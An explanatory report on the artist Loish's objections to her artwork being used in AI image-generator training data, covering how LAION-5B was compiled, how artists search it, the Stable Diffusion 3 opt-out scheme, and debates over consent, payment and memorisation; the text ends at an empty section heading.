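# Loish on her artwork in AI training datasets, opt-outs and consent

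## How does an artist's work get into a training dataset, and how can she find it?

Loish is the working name of Lois van Baarle, a Dutch digital artist. In December 2022 she publicly objected to the use of her artwork, without consent or payment, to train AI image generators, as Xquissive reported in *Artists are making a statement against AI art* (2022). These programs make pictures from written descriptions. They learn to do this from a training dataset, a collection of captioned images that can run to billions of items. The best-known public one is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web image links with captions, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. In August 2022 the company Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had trained on parts of that list.

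Loish writes in her website's *FAQ* that she has worked as a freelance artist in the Netherlands since finishing animation school in August 2009. She started with odd jobs in animation, moved on to concept art for web games, and then designed characters for animation, toys and big-budget video games. Her income now comes from Patreon, a site where fans pay artists by subscription, and from artbooks, prints and limited-release products. Much of this depends on a following she built online. She has posted her pictures since 2003, at first on oekaki boards (web forums with a built-in drawing tool), DeviantArt and her own site. From about 2009 onward, she also posted them on Tumblr, Instagram, Facebook and Twitter.

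Loish has posted on that many sites for twenty years, so web crawlers, the programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find, have very likely come across her work many times. She also reports that strangers have printed her art on clothing, phone cases and book covers without permission, and a shop that sells such things normally shows the picture on its own pages, where crawlers can find it too. A site owner can use a small file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but Loish controls that file only on her own site.

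### How LAION built the list

LAION started from the data of Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) puts a recent snapshot at around 3 billion web pages. The code of a page contains a tag for each image, with the address of the image file and often an "alt text", a short description that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors and that search engines use to index the picture. LAION's software kept the tags that had alt text and used that text as captions, so an artist who carefully described her pictures for blind visitors was also unknowingly writing training captions.

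LAION then downloaded the pictures using about 300 small cloud machines in parallel, each processing 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes. The software discarded image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant, very large or possibly malicious files.

The last filter did most of the cutting. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. CLIP's training gives a picture and a fitting description vectors that point in similar directions. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v*, the measure of fit is their cosine similarity:

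cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images and left just under 6 billion: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with captions whose language the software could not identify. The paper describes no step for checking who made a picture or on what terms they had published it.

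Each record in the finished dataset holds the image's address, caption, dimensions, CLIP score, and estimates of whether it has a watermark or is pornographic, but not the image itself. LAION's *FAQ* describes its datasets as indexes to the internet and explains that LAION discarded the photos after computing the scores. Spawning, an organisation that builds tools for artists who want a say in AI training, notes in *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* that anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images again from the listed addresses, sometimes months or years later. Its post *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that LAION-5B has no column for the web page on which a link appeared. Anything that page said about the artist or the licence is therefore missing from the dataset unless it was also in the alt text.

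Developers rarely use the whole list. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion was trained on three subsets: the English-language records, a high-resolution set of 170 million images, and LAION-Aesthetics, which a simple predictor built on top of CLIP had selected for visual appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit, tested the predictor on about 330,000 images from two art datasets. The predictor gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists. In LAION's own data, it also disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women. Loish writes that she wants her paintings to look stylised, which the predictor seems to favour less, but it is hard to say how her pictures would score.

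Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research. Developers have mostly ignored such warnings, according to Knowing Machines' *models all the way*, an investigation of the dataset. It reports that two commercial image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were trained partly on LAION-5B.

### What Baio and Willison found in 12 million records

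Few people could open files this large, let alone search them. In August 2022, the month of Stable Diffusion's release, the writer Andy Baio and the programmer Simon Willison put a small, searchable part of the data online. Willison built the search tool and Baio did most of the analysis, as Willison (2022) explains in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*. They took the 12,096,835 records with a predicted aesthetic score of 6 or higher (Willison, 2022, *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*). This is about half of one percent of the English-language records, and because it includes only high-scoring images, its proportions may not hold for the rest.

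Willison counted the records by the server that hosted the image. Five servers came out on top:

| Server | Site | Records | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.pinimg.com | Pinterest | 1,043,949 | 8.6% |
| render.fineartamerica.com | Fine Art America (prints) | 601,106 | 5.0% |
| us.123rf.com | 123RF (stock images) | 497,244 | 4.1% |
| cdn.shopify.com | Shopify (online shops) | 241,632 | 2.0% |
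| photos.smugmug.com | SmugMug (photo hosting) | 225,582 | 1.9% |

Pinterest was the largest source of images, which is awkward for artists because its users mostly save pictures that other people made. An image's address on Pinterest's server reveals almost nothing about whose work it is. Almost half of all the images came from 100 domains. 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI* lists DeviantArt and Tumblr, where Loish has posted for years, among the sources.

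Baio and Willison also searched the captions for more than 1,800 artists' names. Thomas Kinkade's name appeared most often, followed by those of Vincent van Gogh, Leonid Afremov and Claude Monet. Willison's query counted only captions that contained an artist's exact name, so the ranking only loosely reflects how many of each artist's works were in the data. If a fan reposted a Loish painting with the caption "mermaid girl", the query didn't count it as hers.

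Neither Willison nor 80 Level mentions Loish. Her *FAQ* says that her work is in databases for generative AI but doesn't explain how she found out. She is very probably right, given how LAION collected its links.

### Searching with Have I Been Trained

In September 2022, Spawning, whose founders include the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon, launched Have I Been Trained, a website for searching the full LAION-5B dataset. An artist can also use it to mark images as opted out of future training. At launch, visitors could search by keyword or by uploading a picture, as The Decoder described in *A new website makes AI training images searchable*. A later version also accepts a web domain and lists the dataset's images from that domain, according to Xataka On's *'Have I Been Trained?' Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*.

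Text and image searches on the site return near matches as well as exact ones. LAION's own search tool shows how this can work. Clay, a LAION member, explains in *Automating image collection* that the tool keeps an index of CLIP vectors for all the images and captions. It converts each query, whether a phrase or a picture, into a vector and returns the records whose vectors are closest. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched for an armchair that looks like an apple, the first result was a picture captioned "Green Apple Chair".

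A person has to check the results of an image search. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) describes a search for one of the writer's own published photographs that returned a result marked "97% similarity". Another search returned different pictures from the same shoot. The percentage measures how alike two images are, and a different photograph of a similar scene can also score high, so the photographer had to recognise the work to confirm a match.

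The picture search matters most when the caption is useless. The Decoder reports that a woman known on Twitter as Lapine found a photograph of her face that her doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. Her name was not attached to the image, so searching for it would not have found the photograph. She does not know how the photograph got from the file to the web.

The painter Kelly McKernan gave one of the fullest accounts by an artist. In a December 2022 Facebook post quoted by Xquissive, McKernan reported finding "nearly all of my artwork shared online since 2010" through the site. McKernan also mentioned being credited on Wikipedia's page about AI art, along with the illustrator Yoshitaka Amano, as a "style prompt", a name users type to get pictures in that artist's style. Loish had been posting for seven years longer, so a search for her pictures might well give a similar result,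 but she is not known to have published one.

### What a match proves

A match proves that LAION-5B contains a link to the picture, with the caption shown, but not that a given generator trained on the picture. The developer may have used a subset that leaves it out, or the link may have stopped working or led to a different image by the time the developer downloaded the files. Spawning gives the example of an address that once returned a cactus and later returns a platypus.

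The inference is still fairly strong for Stable Diffusion. Its training images came from the English-language records, so a picture with an English caption was on the list they were drawn from. The inference can be very weak for other generators. The Decoder named OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the systems trained on LAION-5B, but OpenAI has never published that model's training data.

Measuring how much one artist's pictures influenced a generator's output is even harder. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), which covers the type of system behind Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They generated an image, removed one piece of the training data, and generated the image again as though the model had never been trained on that piece. In one test, which Yavuz (2026) describes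 in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, they used a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists and produced a version of the image for each artist left out. The larger the training set, the less a single omission changed the result, an effect Dai and Gifford call attribution decay.

They also checked that their shortcut for removing data did not cause the effect. They trained 1,282 small models from scratch, nearly all of them with one image left out, on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. The influence of a single image again fell as the set grew.

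Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, reported that it is impossible to draw a direct causal link from an output to a particular work. That claim is stronger than the "often" in the title of Dai and Gifford's paper. The models they tested with text prompts were trained on at most 162,770 pictures of faces, far fewer than LAION's 2.3 billion English records, although the trend suggests that single works matter even less at the larger scale. Their method also removes only one contributor at a time, and a model that doesn't depend on any one of 744 artists may still depend entirely on the 744 together. Yavuz adds that parodies and glimpses of David Hockney's paintings may remain in a dataset after the paintings themselves are removed, a problem that applies to any widely copied artist.

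### Why a search can come up empty

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a match. A name search depends on captions, and the captions on Loish's pictures may include "Loish", "Lois van Baarle" or neither. A search for her domain, loish.net, would miss pictures she posted on Instagram or a stranger saved to Pinterest. Each copy of a picture at a different address is a separate record, so she can't tell from one match how many others there are. The dataset holds only links to the pictures, so the search site has trouble showing one that has since been taken off the web, even if a developer downloaded it before then.

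The public also can't search much of the data used for training. In 2022 Schuhmann and colleagues listed private datasets that companies had built for image-text models. The largest, built for a model called BASIC, had 6.6 billion pairs, more than LAION-5B.

Searching has become harder since then. In December 2023 LAION withdrew LAION-5B after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which addressed the illegal material but not the artists' complaint. LAION still refuses copyright owners' requests to remove links to their work, citing research exceptions in EU and German law. It does delete entries that contain personal data, such as a picture of the person who asks, from the copies it controls and from future releases. It cannot delete them from old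 releases, which people still share directly with each other through torrents.

Willison's search tool has been offline since December 2023. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of data-licensing projects, described Have I Been Trained as under maintenance and dated the site's latest update to September 2025. An artist may not find a public site where she can repeat McKernan's search today.

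## What has Loish said about her work being used, and what does she ask for?

Loish's longest known statement about AI dates from December 2022, during a protest on ArtStation, a site where artists in games, film and media show their portfolios. AI-generated images had begun to appear on its homepage early that month, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) credits the illustrator Nicholas Kole with starting the protest. Kole posted a picture by Alexander Nanitchkov, showing a red "no" sign over the word "AI", and invited others on Twitter to do the same. Copies of it filled the site from Tuesday 13 December, and 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest* reports that thousands of artists took part.

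Loish had written her statement by 15 December, when the blogger Manton Reece quoted from it in *Loish on AI art* and pointed readers to her Tumblr blog. On 17 December, Xquissive reported that she had posted it on Facebook "yesterday", so she may have posted it in the two places on different days. Both writers quoted only parts of the post, and this report relies on those quotations for her wording.

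### Used without consent or pay

Loish objects that the datasets include her artwork without her consent and that she gets "zero compensation", although the generators "cost money to use, and are a commercial product". LAION's way of collecting links makes the first claim very probable, and later sources connect her name with AI more directly. *BRAT* (2024) is a research paper on textual inversion, a method for teaching an existing image generator a new subject or style from a few examples. Its appendix lists Loish first among the artists in its style dataset, with links to her DeviantArt, Instagram and website. Midlibrary, a catalogue of styles for Midjourney, has a page under her name. Neither source proves what Stability AI or Midjourney trained on in 2022, but the *BRAT* dataset shows that at least one research project collected her work for its style.

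The claim about commercial products is a little too broad, because Stable Diffusion was open source and people could run it without paying Stability AI. But companies quickly built on it. Zach Evans, who worked for Stability AI on music, said that a month after its release there was already "a year's worth of product releases" based on it. Vice reported that Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into fantasy portraits, was number one in the US App Store in the week of the protest.

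In the FAQ on her website, Loish discusses AI training in her answer about what to do about stolen art, alongside bootleg phone cases and book covers. She writes that her work has been "uploaded to databases" for generative AI "under the guise of 'fair use'", the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. She acknowledges that some people see a legal grey area but calls this use "a blatant breach of my copyright". A court might not agree. "Uploaded" is also imprecise for LAION-5B, which contains links to images rather than the images themselves.

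Loish recommends responding to ordinary bootlegs with a DMCA takedown (a formal demand under US copyright law that a website remove the material) and then a lawyer's letter. She doesn't mention trying either on an AI company. A takedown may get a picture off a website, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the picture.

The FAQ also links to a longer post about her opinions on generative AI, which may be the December statement. She has made no known comment on Have I Been Trained, Spawning, or the opt-out that Stability AI announced in the same week as her statement.

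### Why did musicians get better terms?

Loish wrote that Stability AI had a music generator that used only royalty-free music. She quoted the company's explanation that diffusion models are "prone to memorization and overfitting", so releasing one trained on copyrighted data could cause legal trouble. She asked, "Why is the work of visual artists being treated differently?"

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, learns by adding noise to examples and then removing it, until it can turn pure noise into something new. TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* defines memorisation as a model storing particular training examples and being able to reproduce them, instead of learning patterns that carry over to new data. Overfitting is closely related, and happens when a model fits its training examples so tightly, including their accidental details, that it does badly on anything new.

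The music generator was Dance Diffusion. Harmonai, an organisation that Weights & Biases' *A Gentle Introduction to Dance Diffusion* describes as part of Stability AI, released it in September 2022. It came as six models, each with its own training data:

- clips from glitch.cool, a community of music producers
- a small and a large selection from the musician Jonathan Mann's "Song A Day" project (two models)
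- piano recordings from a research dataset called MAESTRO
- the Unlocked Recordings collection
- recordings of Canada geese

Evans, who led the work, told TechCrunch in *AI music generators could be a boon for artists — but also problematic* that all the data was in the public domain, under Creative Commons licences (which let others reuse a work), or contributed by artists. He called the method "opt-in only". So Loish was broadly right about the released models, though "royalty-free" understates the terms, since some musicians had agreed to take part.

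Evans also confirmed the gist of the reason she quoted, but in different words, and the source of her exact quotation is unclear. In Weights & Biases' *Harmonai, Dance Diffusion and The Audio Generation Revolution*, a September 2022 interview, he said he had no full set of tests to show that a model had memorised nothing. Until he had one, he would not release models trained on copyrighted music that worried him. He mentioned Napster, the file-sharing service that music copyright had "brought down", and the RIAA, the American record industry's trade body.

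But in the same interview, Harmonai appears less scrupulous than Loish's comparison suggests. Evans had been testing models internally on electronic music without releasing them, so his caution applied to releasing a model and not necessarily to training one. He also hoped to have a model of "all known music" one day. Claire L. Evans of the band YACHT told TechCrunch that she had "no illusion" that Harmonai had chosen its data for ethical reasons. She attributed the choice to strict music copyright and the industry's readiness to enforce it. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* reports similar worries about risk from other firms. If these accounts are right, the answer to Loish's question is that AI companies using illustrators' work had no equivalent of the record labels to fear.

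The comparison has limits. Dance Diffusion was a research project that made clips of about one and a half to three seconds, so Stability AI gave up much less by restricting its training data than it would have with Stable Diffusion. Also, not every AI company avoided using musicians' work. OpenAI had trained Jukebox, an earlier music generator, on 1.2 million songs, and Mann told TechCrunch that it had done so without the permission of thousands of artists.

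The charge holds up well against Stability AI in particular. Evans built Dance Diffusion by adapting code for image diffusion, and said that much of the same mathematics applied. Image models can memorise training data too. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) describes leading some of the first studies to show that models can output training text and images verbatim. If this risk justified holding back a music model, Stability AI owed artists an explanation of why it did not justify holding back an image model. In a statement to the US Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) defended its training as "acceptable and transformative" and protected by fair use.

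The difference in treatment continued after her post. In 2024 the company released another music and sound model, trained on recordings under two permissive Creative Commons licences (Stability AI, *Stable Audio Open*). By then its head of audio, Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned over the company's policy of training on copyrighted work (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

### Is training like taking inspiration?

In *Permission & how to contact me*, Loish lets other artists use her art as a reference, including for "style borrowing" and trying out her way of painting. She asks them to link to the picture they used and to credit her. Anyone may have her art tattooed without asking, and she wants only a photo in return, with an optional tip. Anyone who wants to use her art commercially must write to her, explain why and how they want to use it, and get a licence.

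In practice this mostly separates people from companies, but the rule is about use, so a lone seller of phone cases needs a licence just as a game studio does. She objects to companies taking her pictures to build a product, which happens before a generator can imitate her style. Her complaint can't be about imitation alone, since she lets people imitate her style.

Loish could hardly object to learning from others, since she learned that way herself. She names anime and manga, French comics, the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha and Disney's *The Little Mermaid* as early influences, and she drew a lot of fan art of the film's heroine. She told Hatton (2023), in *Shaping Loish*, that as a teenager she spent hours on the websites of artists she had found through oekaki boards. She describes her style as a mix of these influences and advises others to draw on many sources rather than one or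 two. A defender of AI could argue that image generators do roughly the same thing.

Loish rejected the comparison in her statement. She wrote that her art is "literally being fed into these generators" and "spat back out" by a program with "no inherent sense of what is respectful to artists". As long as her art is "literally integrated" into the system, she regards the result as commercial use without her consent.

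The best reply is that a model keeps very little of each image. Understanding AI's *Copyright lawsuits pose a serious threat to generative AI* stresses that training adjusts the model's parameters only "slightly" after each one. The model is supposed to learn general features of dogs, beaches or watercolours, not how to rebuild any one picture. A week after Loish's statement, Willison (2022) quoted Danny O'Brien's remark that a file of 4.2 GiB "isn't a heist of every single artwork on the Internet". The arithmetic supports him, since 4.2 GiB is about 4.5 billion bytes, or roughly two for each of LAION-5B's 2.32 billion English-language records, enough for two letters of text.

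A model could still have stored a few pictures much more fully than the two-byte average. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) calls memorisation "generally uncommon". Pictures that recur many times in the data are the most likely to be memorised, and people have copied Loish's work a lot. Still, no one is known to have extracted one of her paintings from a model. Vice reported that artists had found their own mangled signatures in generated images, but this is weak evidence of copying, because a model that had only learned that paintings tend to have a scribble in the corner would produce much the same thing.

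So "spat back out" probably misdescribes what usually happens, and "literally integrated" is at best misleading. But this point shouldn't decide the whole dispute. Carlini complains that lawyers cite his papers on privacy and security both for and against the claim that models violate copyright. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) criticises research that treats a model's ability to reproduce its training data as settling the legal question of copying.

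Much of Loish's objection doesn't depend on the claim about storage. To train a model, a developer downloads copies of pictures and processes them to make a product, whether or not the finished model can reproduce any of them. Her policy requires companies to ask before using her art commercially. Her permission to artists doesn't obviously cover training, since she gave it for making "your own" art, on the condition that artists who borrow her style say so and link back. Generators don't provide this credit, and Dai and Gifford's work on attribution decay suggests that they often couldn't, even if their developers wanted them to.

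The size of the imitator also matters. *Refreshed opinions on AI art* (Freethought Blogs, 2025) compares imitation by an independent artist with imitation by Disney, and likens image generators more to Disney. The blogger isn't outraged, though, because the generators take "quite little" from each image and transform it.

The two sides disagree mainly about what would make the use wrong. Loish has a weak case for nearly all her pictures if the wrong depends on how much of a painting ends up in the model. But if it is wrong to use someone's work to build a product without asking, the two-byte figure doesn't rebut her objection, though it may affect how much she should be paid.

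### What she wants from platforms

Loish also wrote that platforms should do "everything they can" to prevent their content from being scraped (collected automatically) for these databases. This request makes sense given her FAQ, where she writes that the only sure way to keep others from using your art is never to show it. She advises against that because the work would then never find an audience.

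ArtStation offered much less. On 14 December it declined to ban AI images, saying it did not want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research and commercialization". It promised tags with which artists could refuse AI training but would not apply them by default, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. Xquissive reported on 17 December that the "NoAI" tag would add a machine-readable notice to a project's page, and that new terms would forbid scraping tagged work for AI. Both measures work only if scrapers comply, and even a perfect block would not protect pictures that had already been collected. Kole called the measures "inadequate and insulting". Loish's reaction isn't known, but a tag that artists must add themselves seems to fall short of "everything they can".

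### Consent and payment are separate demands

Loish opposes AI art but would accept it once there is an "ethically sourced database" that pays artists for "the use of their images". She also wrote that companies should not exploit art without consent, and that artists deserve compensation when someone exploits their work commercially. A scheme could meet one of these demands without the other. For example, a government could let developers train on everything but make them pay into a fund for artists, which would give Loish money but no way to refuse. Artists could also donate their pictures, so that the developer had their consent but paid nothing.

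Dance Diffusion seems close to the second case. Evans said Mann had been "generous enough" to give Harmonai his songs, and he spoke of data the community had given. But Water & Music lists Harmonai among companies whose music was "ethically bought out" from its creators. If Evans's account is more reliable, since he was in charge of the project, the music model Loish cited as an example of fairer treatment would not clearly meet her own condition on payment.

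Loish's permissions page suggests that she puts consent first. She gives some permissions for free, to artists and people who want tattoos, and she asks commercial users for their reasons before agreeing to anything, which only makes sense if she might refuse. But she doesn't say this explicitly about AI, and good enough pay might satisfy her.

Loish leaves most of the practical terms open. She doesn't say how much artists should be paid, or whether they should be paid per picture, per generated image or from a share of revenue. She also doesn't say whether the non-profit LAION, the company that trained the model, or an app such as Lensa that sells the results should pay. Her position on academic projects like *BRAT* is unclear, because her statement is mainly about commercial use, but her condition for accepting AI art refers to "the use of their images" without limiting it to commercial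 use.

Her largest omission is what should happen to the models that already exist. Future models could be trained on an ethically sourced database, but Stable Diffusion had been public for almost four months when she wrote, and people had copies of it on their own computers. She doesn't say whether its makers should withdraw it, retrain it without her pictures or pay for what they had already used.

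## Would the opt-out schemes meet her conditions?

On 14 December 2022, during the ArtStation protest, Spawning announced that artists could keep their pictures out of Stability AI's next image generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Loish isn't known to have commented on the offer, so this section infers whether it would satisfy her from what she asked for: consent before use, payment, and platforms that do all they can to prevent scraping.

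### How artists opted out

Artists opted out by searching for their work on Have I Been Trained and marking the images they wanted left out. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the process time-consuming and unintuitive in AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*. Artists had to upload their pictures one at a time, look through the results for each and opt out every match separately. Spawning then reviewed each claim by hand, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Spawning was working on a tool for removing many of one artist's images at once, but didn't finish it in time.

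Dryhurst said in MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022) that artists initially had "around a couple of weeks" to respond. The final deadline was 3 March 2023, eleven weeks after the announcement. Spawning then reported that artists had opted out 80 million works, though the figure is 78 million in the statement quoted in HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*.

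Only about 40,000 of these, or one in 2,000, came from individuals using Have I Been Trained. The rest came from platforms acting in bulk, mainly ArtStation and the stock-image library Shutterstock. But the 40,000 figure probably understates how many individuals made a choice. Artists had to turn on ArtStation's "NoAI" setting themselves, so if ArtStation passed on only the tagged projects, a person had chosen to protect each one.

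Eighty million opt-out requests equal about 1.4% of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion records, or 3.4% of the 2.32 billion with English captions. Neither percentage is a good measure of what artists want, because LAION-5B is full of shop photos, stock images and other pictures that no illustrator would have looked for, and many artists didn't know the scheme existed. The other 98.6% therefore shouldn't be read as consent. The count also doesn't show how many images Stability AI actually left out.

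Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that if opting out one image takes a minute and an artist's time is worth $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would cost artists $25 million, about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised at the time. Artists actually spent far less because platforms handled nearly all the opt-outs. But bulk removal from ArtStation doesn't cover copies elsewhere, and Loish's pictures are on many sites. At a minute each, opting out a thousand copies would take her about 17 hours.

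### Did Stability AI keep its promise?

In May 2023 Stability AI told the US Congress that it "will honor opt-out requests" in upcoming releases (*Implications of AI for the Creative Process*). Two months later its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Digiday reported that he said the company had received more than 160 million opt-out requests but did not say how many came from individuals. He also said it was still working on a system to honour them, according to Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee’s AI Hearing*.

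These statements are promises, all made before Stable Diffusion 3 came out in 2024, and they don't show whether Stability AI removed the marked images. An outsider could check only with a list of the training images. In written answers to the senators, Brooks (2023) accepted that some developers would keep their datasets closed, but he wrote that developers should screen their data for opt-outs.

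The promise was also voluntary. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, said he saw "no legal reason" for it, VentureBeat reported. He wanted to see how models trained on different data would differ. A company that regards training as fair use doesn't think it needs permission, so it can stop offering an opt-out.

Spawning has since tried to make opt-outs less dependent on a single deal. It designed ai.txt, a file in which a site owner can say whether AI developers may use the site's media. Software reads the file when it downloads the media for training, which may be years after LAION or someone else listed the link, so the owner has time to change her mind. Few sites have adopted it. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a survey by a standards body for news media, found the file at 4 of 502 publishers. Spawning also built Source.Plus, a tool for assembling training data that doesn't infringe copyright.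 *Announcing Source.Plus* presents the tool as a step towards "fully consenting model training". That aim is much closer to Loish's "ethically sourced database" than the 2022 opt-out was.

### Is silence consent?

The opt-out gave Loish a way to refuse, which Stability AI had not offered before. But she wants companies to ask first, and under this scheme they could use any picture whose owner said nothing. The concept artist Karla Ortiz complained to MIT Technology Review that "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". Even if Loish had removed all her own pictures, the remaining dataset would have consisted largely of work by people nobody had asked, so it's hard to see how she could call it ethically sourced.

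Silence could count as a weak form of consent if artists generally knew they could opt out. Ed Newton-Rex, Stability AI's former head of audio, argues that they don't. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that AI developers must ask permission. Newton-Rex concludes that most people who object never learn that they can opt out.

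The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since the poll and the AudioSparx figure cover different people, and some AudioSparx members may have stayed in because they liked the deal. His example of Udemy, the online course site, is more direct: many teachers there heard about an opt-out only after it had closed. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, the oldest and most common way to turn crawlers away. Once the researchers had explained it, many wanted to use it, though most didn't trust AI companies to obey it.

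### Payment and earlier models

The scheme plainly fails Loish's second condition because it paid nobody. Artists got nothing for pictures that stayed in the training data, and opting out was itself unpaid work. When a senator pressed Brooks about payment in July 2023, he answered that for the billions of images in the initial training "there is no arrangement in place", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using ‘Billions’ of Images Without Consent* (2023).

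Stability AI's offer also covered only the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. The company did not offer to withdraw or retrain the versions that people already had on their computers. Newton-Rex writes that no opt-out scheme has ever required a company to retrain its models from scratch. He adds that a company may train a new model on pictures made by an old one, so opted-out work still influences the new model indirectly. Ortiz wanted Stability AI to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work. Loish set no condition about existing models, so the scheme doesn't break one, but it does nothing about the use she was complaining of.

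### Copies on other people's sites

Newton-Rex's most serious practical objection is that opt-outs can miss copies of an artist's work. Opt-outs tied to a web address, such as robots.txt, work only on sites the artist controls. Others are stored in the image file as metadata, which many sites strip out. X, for example, removes some metadata when users upload pictures. Image-recognition software could look for copies instead, but he argues that it would miss altered versions.

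This is a large gap for Loish, since she controls only her own site. Have I Been Trained was better than most alternatives in this respect, because an artist could search with a picture, find a stranger's copy in LAION-5B and mark that too. But she had to find each copy, and she couldn't mark one that someone posted after LAION had made its list.

### The case for a first step

Dryhurst told VentureBeat that Spawning had "no false confidence" it could enforce opt-out requests completely, since anyone can scrape the web. He argued that most people would use a few models from large organisations, and that those organisations had little reason to ignore a ready-made list of objections. An artist could register her wishes once instead of asking each company separately. He hoped the service would serve as a stopgap until laws or industry standards arrived.

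Stability AI made a similar case to Congress. It promised to honour opt-outs and said that Stable Diffusion's training datasets respected robots.txt. The company also said it was exploring opt-out metadata that would stay attached to a picture wherever it went.

Dryhurst's argument is a good practical one. In December 2022 artists had no better way to get their pictures out of a major generator's training data, and a shared register is clearly less work than a separate form for each company. But it depended on the large organisations joining. Kapoor and Narayanan noted a few months later that OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no opt-out at all. They blamed the developers, not Spawning, for the scheme's faults, since the developers profited from the generators and left artists to do the work of objecting.

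None of this resolves Loish's objection about consent. A well-run opt-out can make refusing easier, but the company still assumes by default that it may use the work.

### Would removing her pictures stop imitation?

If Loish did get many of her pictures out of the data, a generator might still be able to imitate her. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images from which a model can produce recognisable imitations of an artist's style. For an artist *j*, it is

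*T*ⱼ = min { *k* : *I*ⱼ(*M*ₖ(*p*ⱼ)) = 1 }

Here *M*ₖ is a model trained on exactly *k* images by that artist, and *p*ⱼ is a prompt that names her. *I*ⱼ is 1 if her style is recognisable in the result and 0 if it isn't.

Measuring this directly would require training a series of models that differ only in how many of her images they have seen. The researchers estimated that even an efficient version would cost around $10 million, so they instead compared artists with different numbers of images in the training data of existing models.

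They selected 400 classical and 400 modern artists. For each one, they counted the images whose captions named the artist, using a classifier to discard those that didn't show the artist's work. Each model then generated 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name. Software scored how closely these resembled the artist's real work. The researchers ranked the artists from fewest images to most and looked for the first point where the scores jumped.

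| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (trained on LAION-400M, an earlier dataset) | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 330 | 292 |

If the modern figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 held for an artist with 1,000 named pictures in the data, she would have to remove nearly 790 of them to get below the threshold. Removing 300 would probably change little. An artist with 250 pictures could get below it by removing about 40. So an opt-out can reduce imitation without removing every copy, but it may have to remove most of them, and removing only the copies from one site may achieve nothing.

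Nobody has published a count for Loish. She has posted for more than twenty years and people often copy her work, so her count may well be far above a few hundred. The estimates apply to art styles as a group, not to any particular artist. Verma and colleagues assume that every image contributes equally to what the model learns and that artists with similar counts are about equally easy to imitate. When they tested the method by training models on new material, their estimates were off by at most 10%, but they didn't test Stable Diffusion 3. A very distinctive style might also need fewer examples than average.

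Even thorough removal of her art from the training data wouldn't stop a determined user from teaching the finished model her style by textual inversion. The Decoder expected such tools to shift responsibility for copyright violations from companies to individuals.

Loish lets other artists borrow her style, so imitation isn't her main complaint. If a company removed 50 of her pictures at her request, its generator might still imitate her just as well, but the company would at least have respected her refusal for those 50.

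### What the platforms have done

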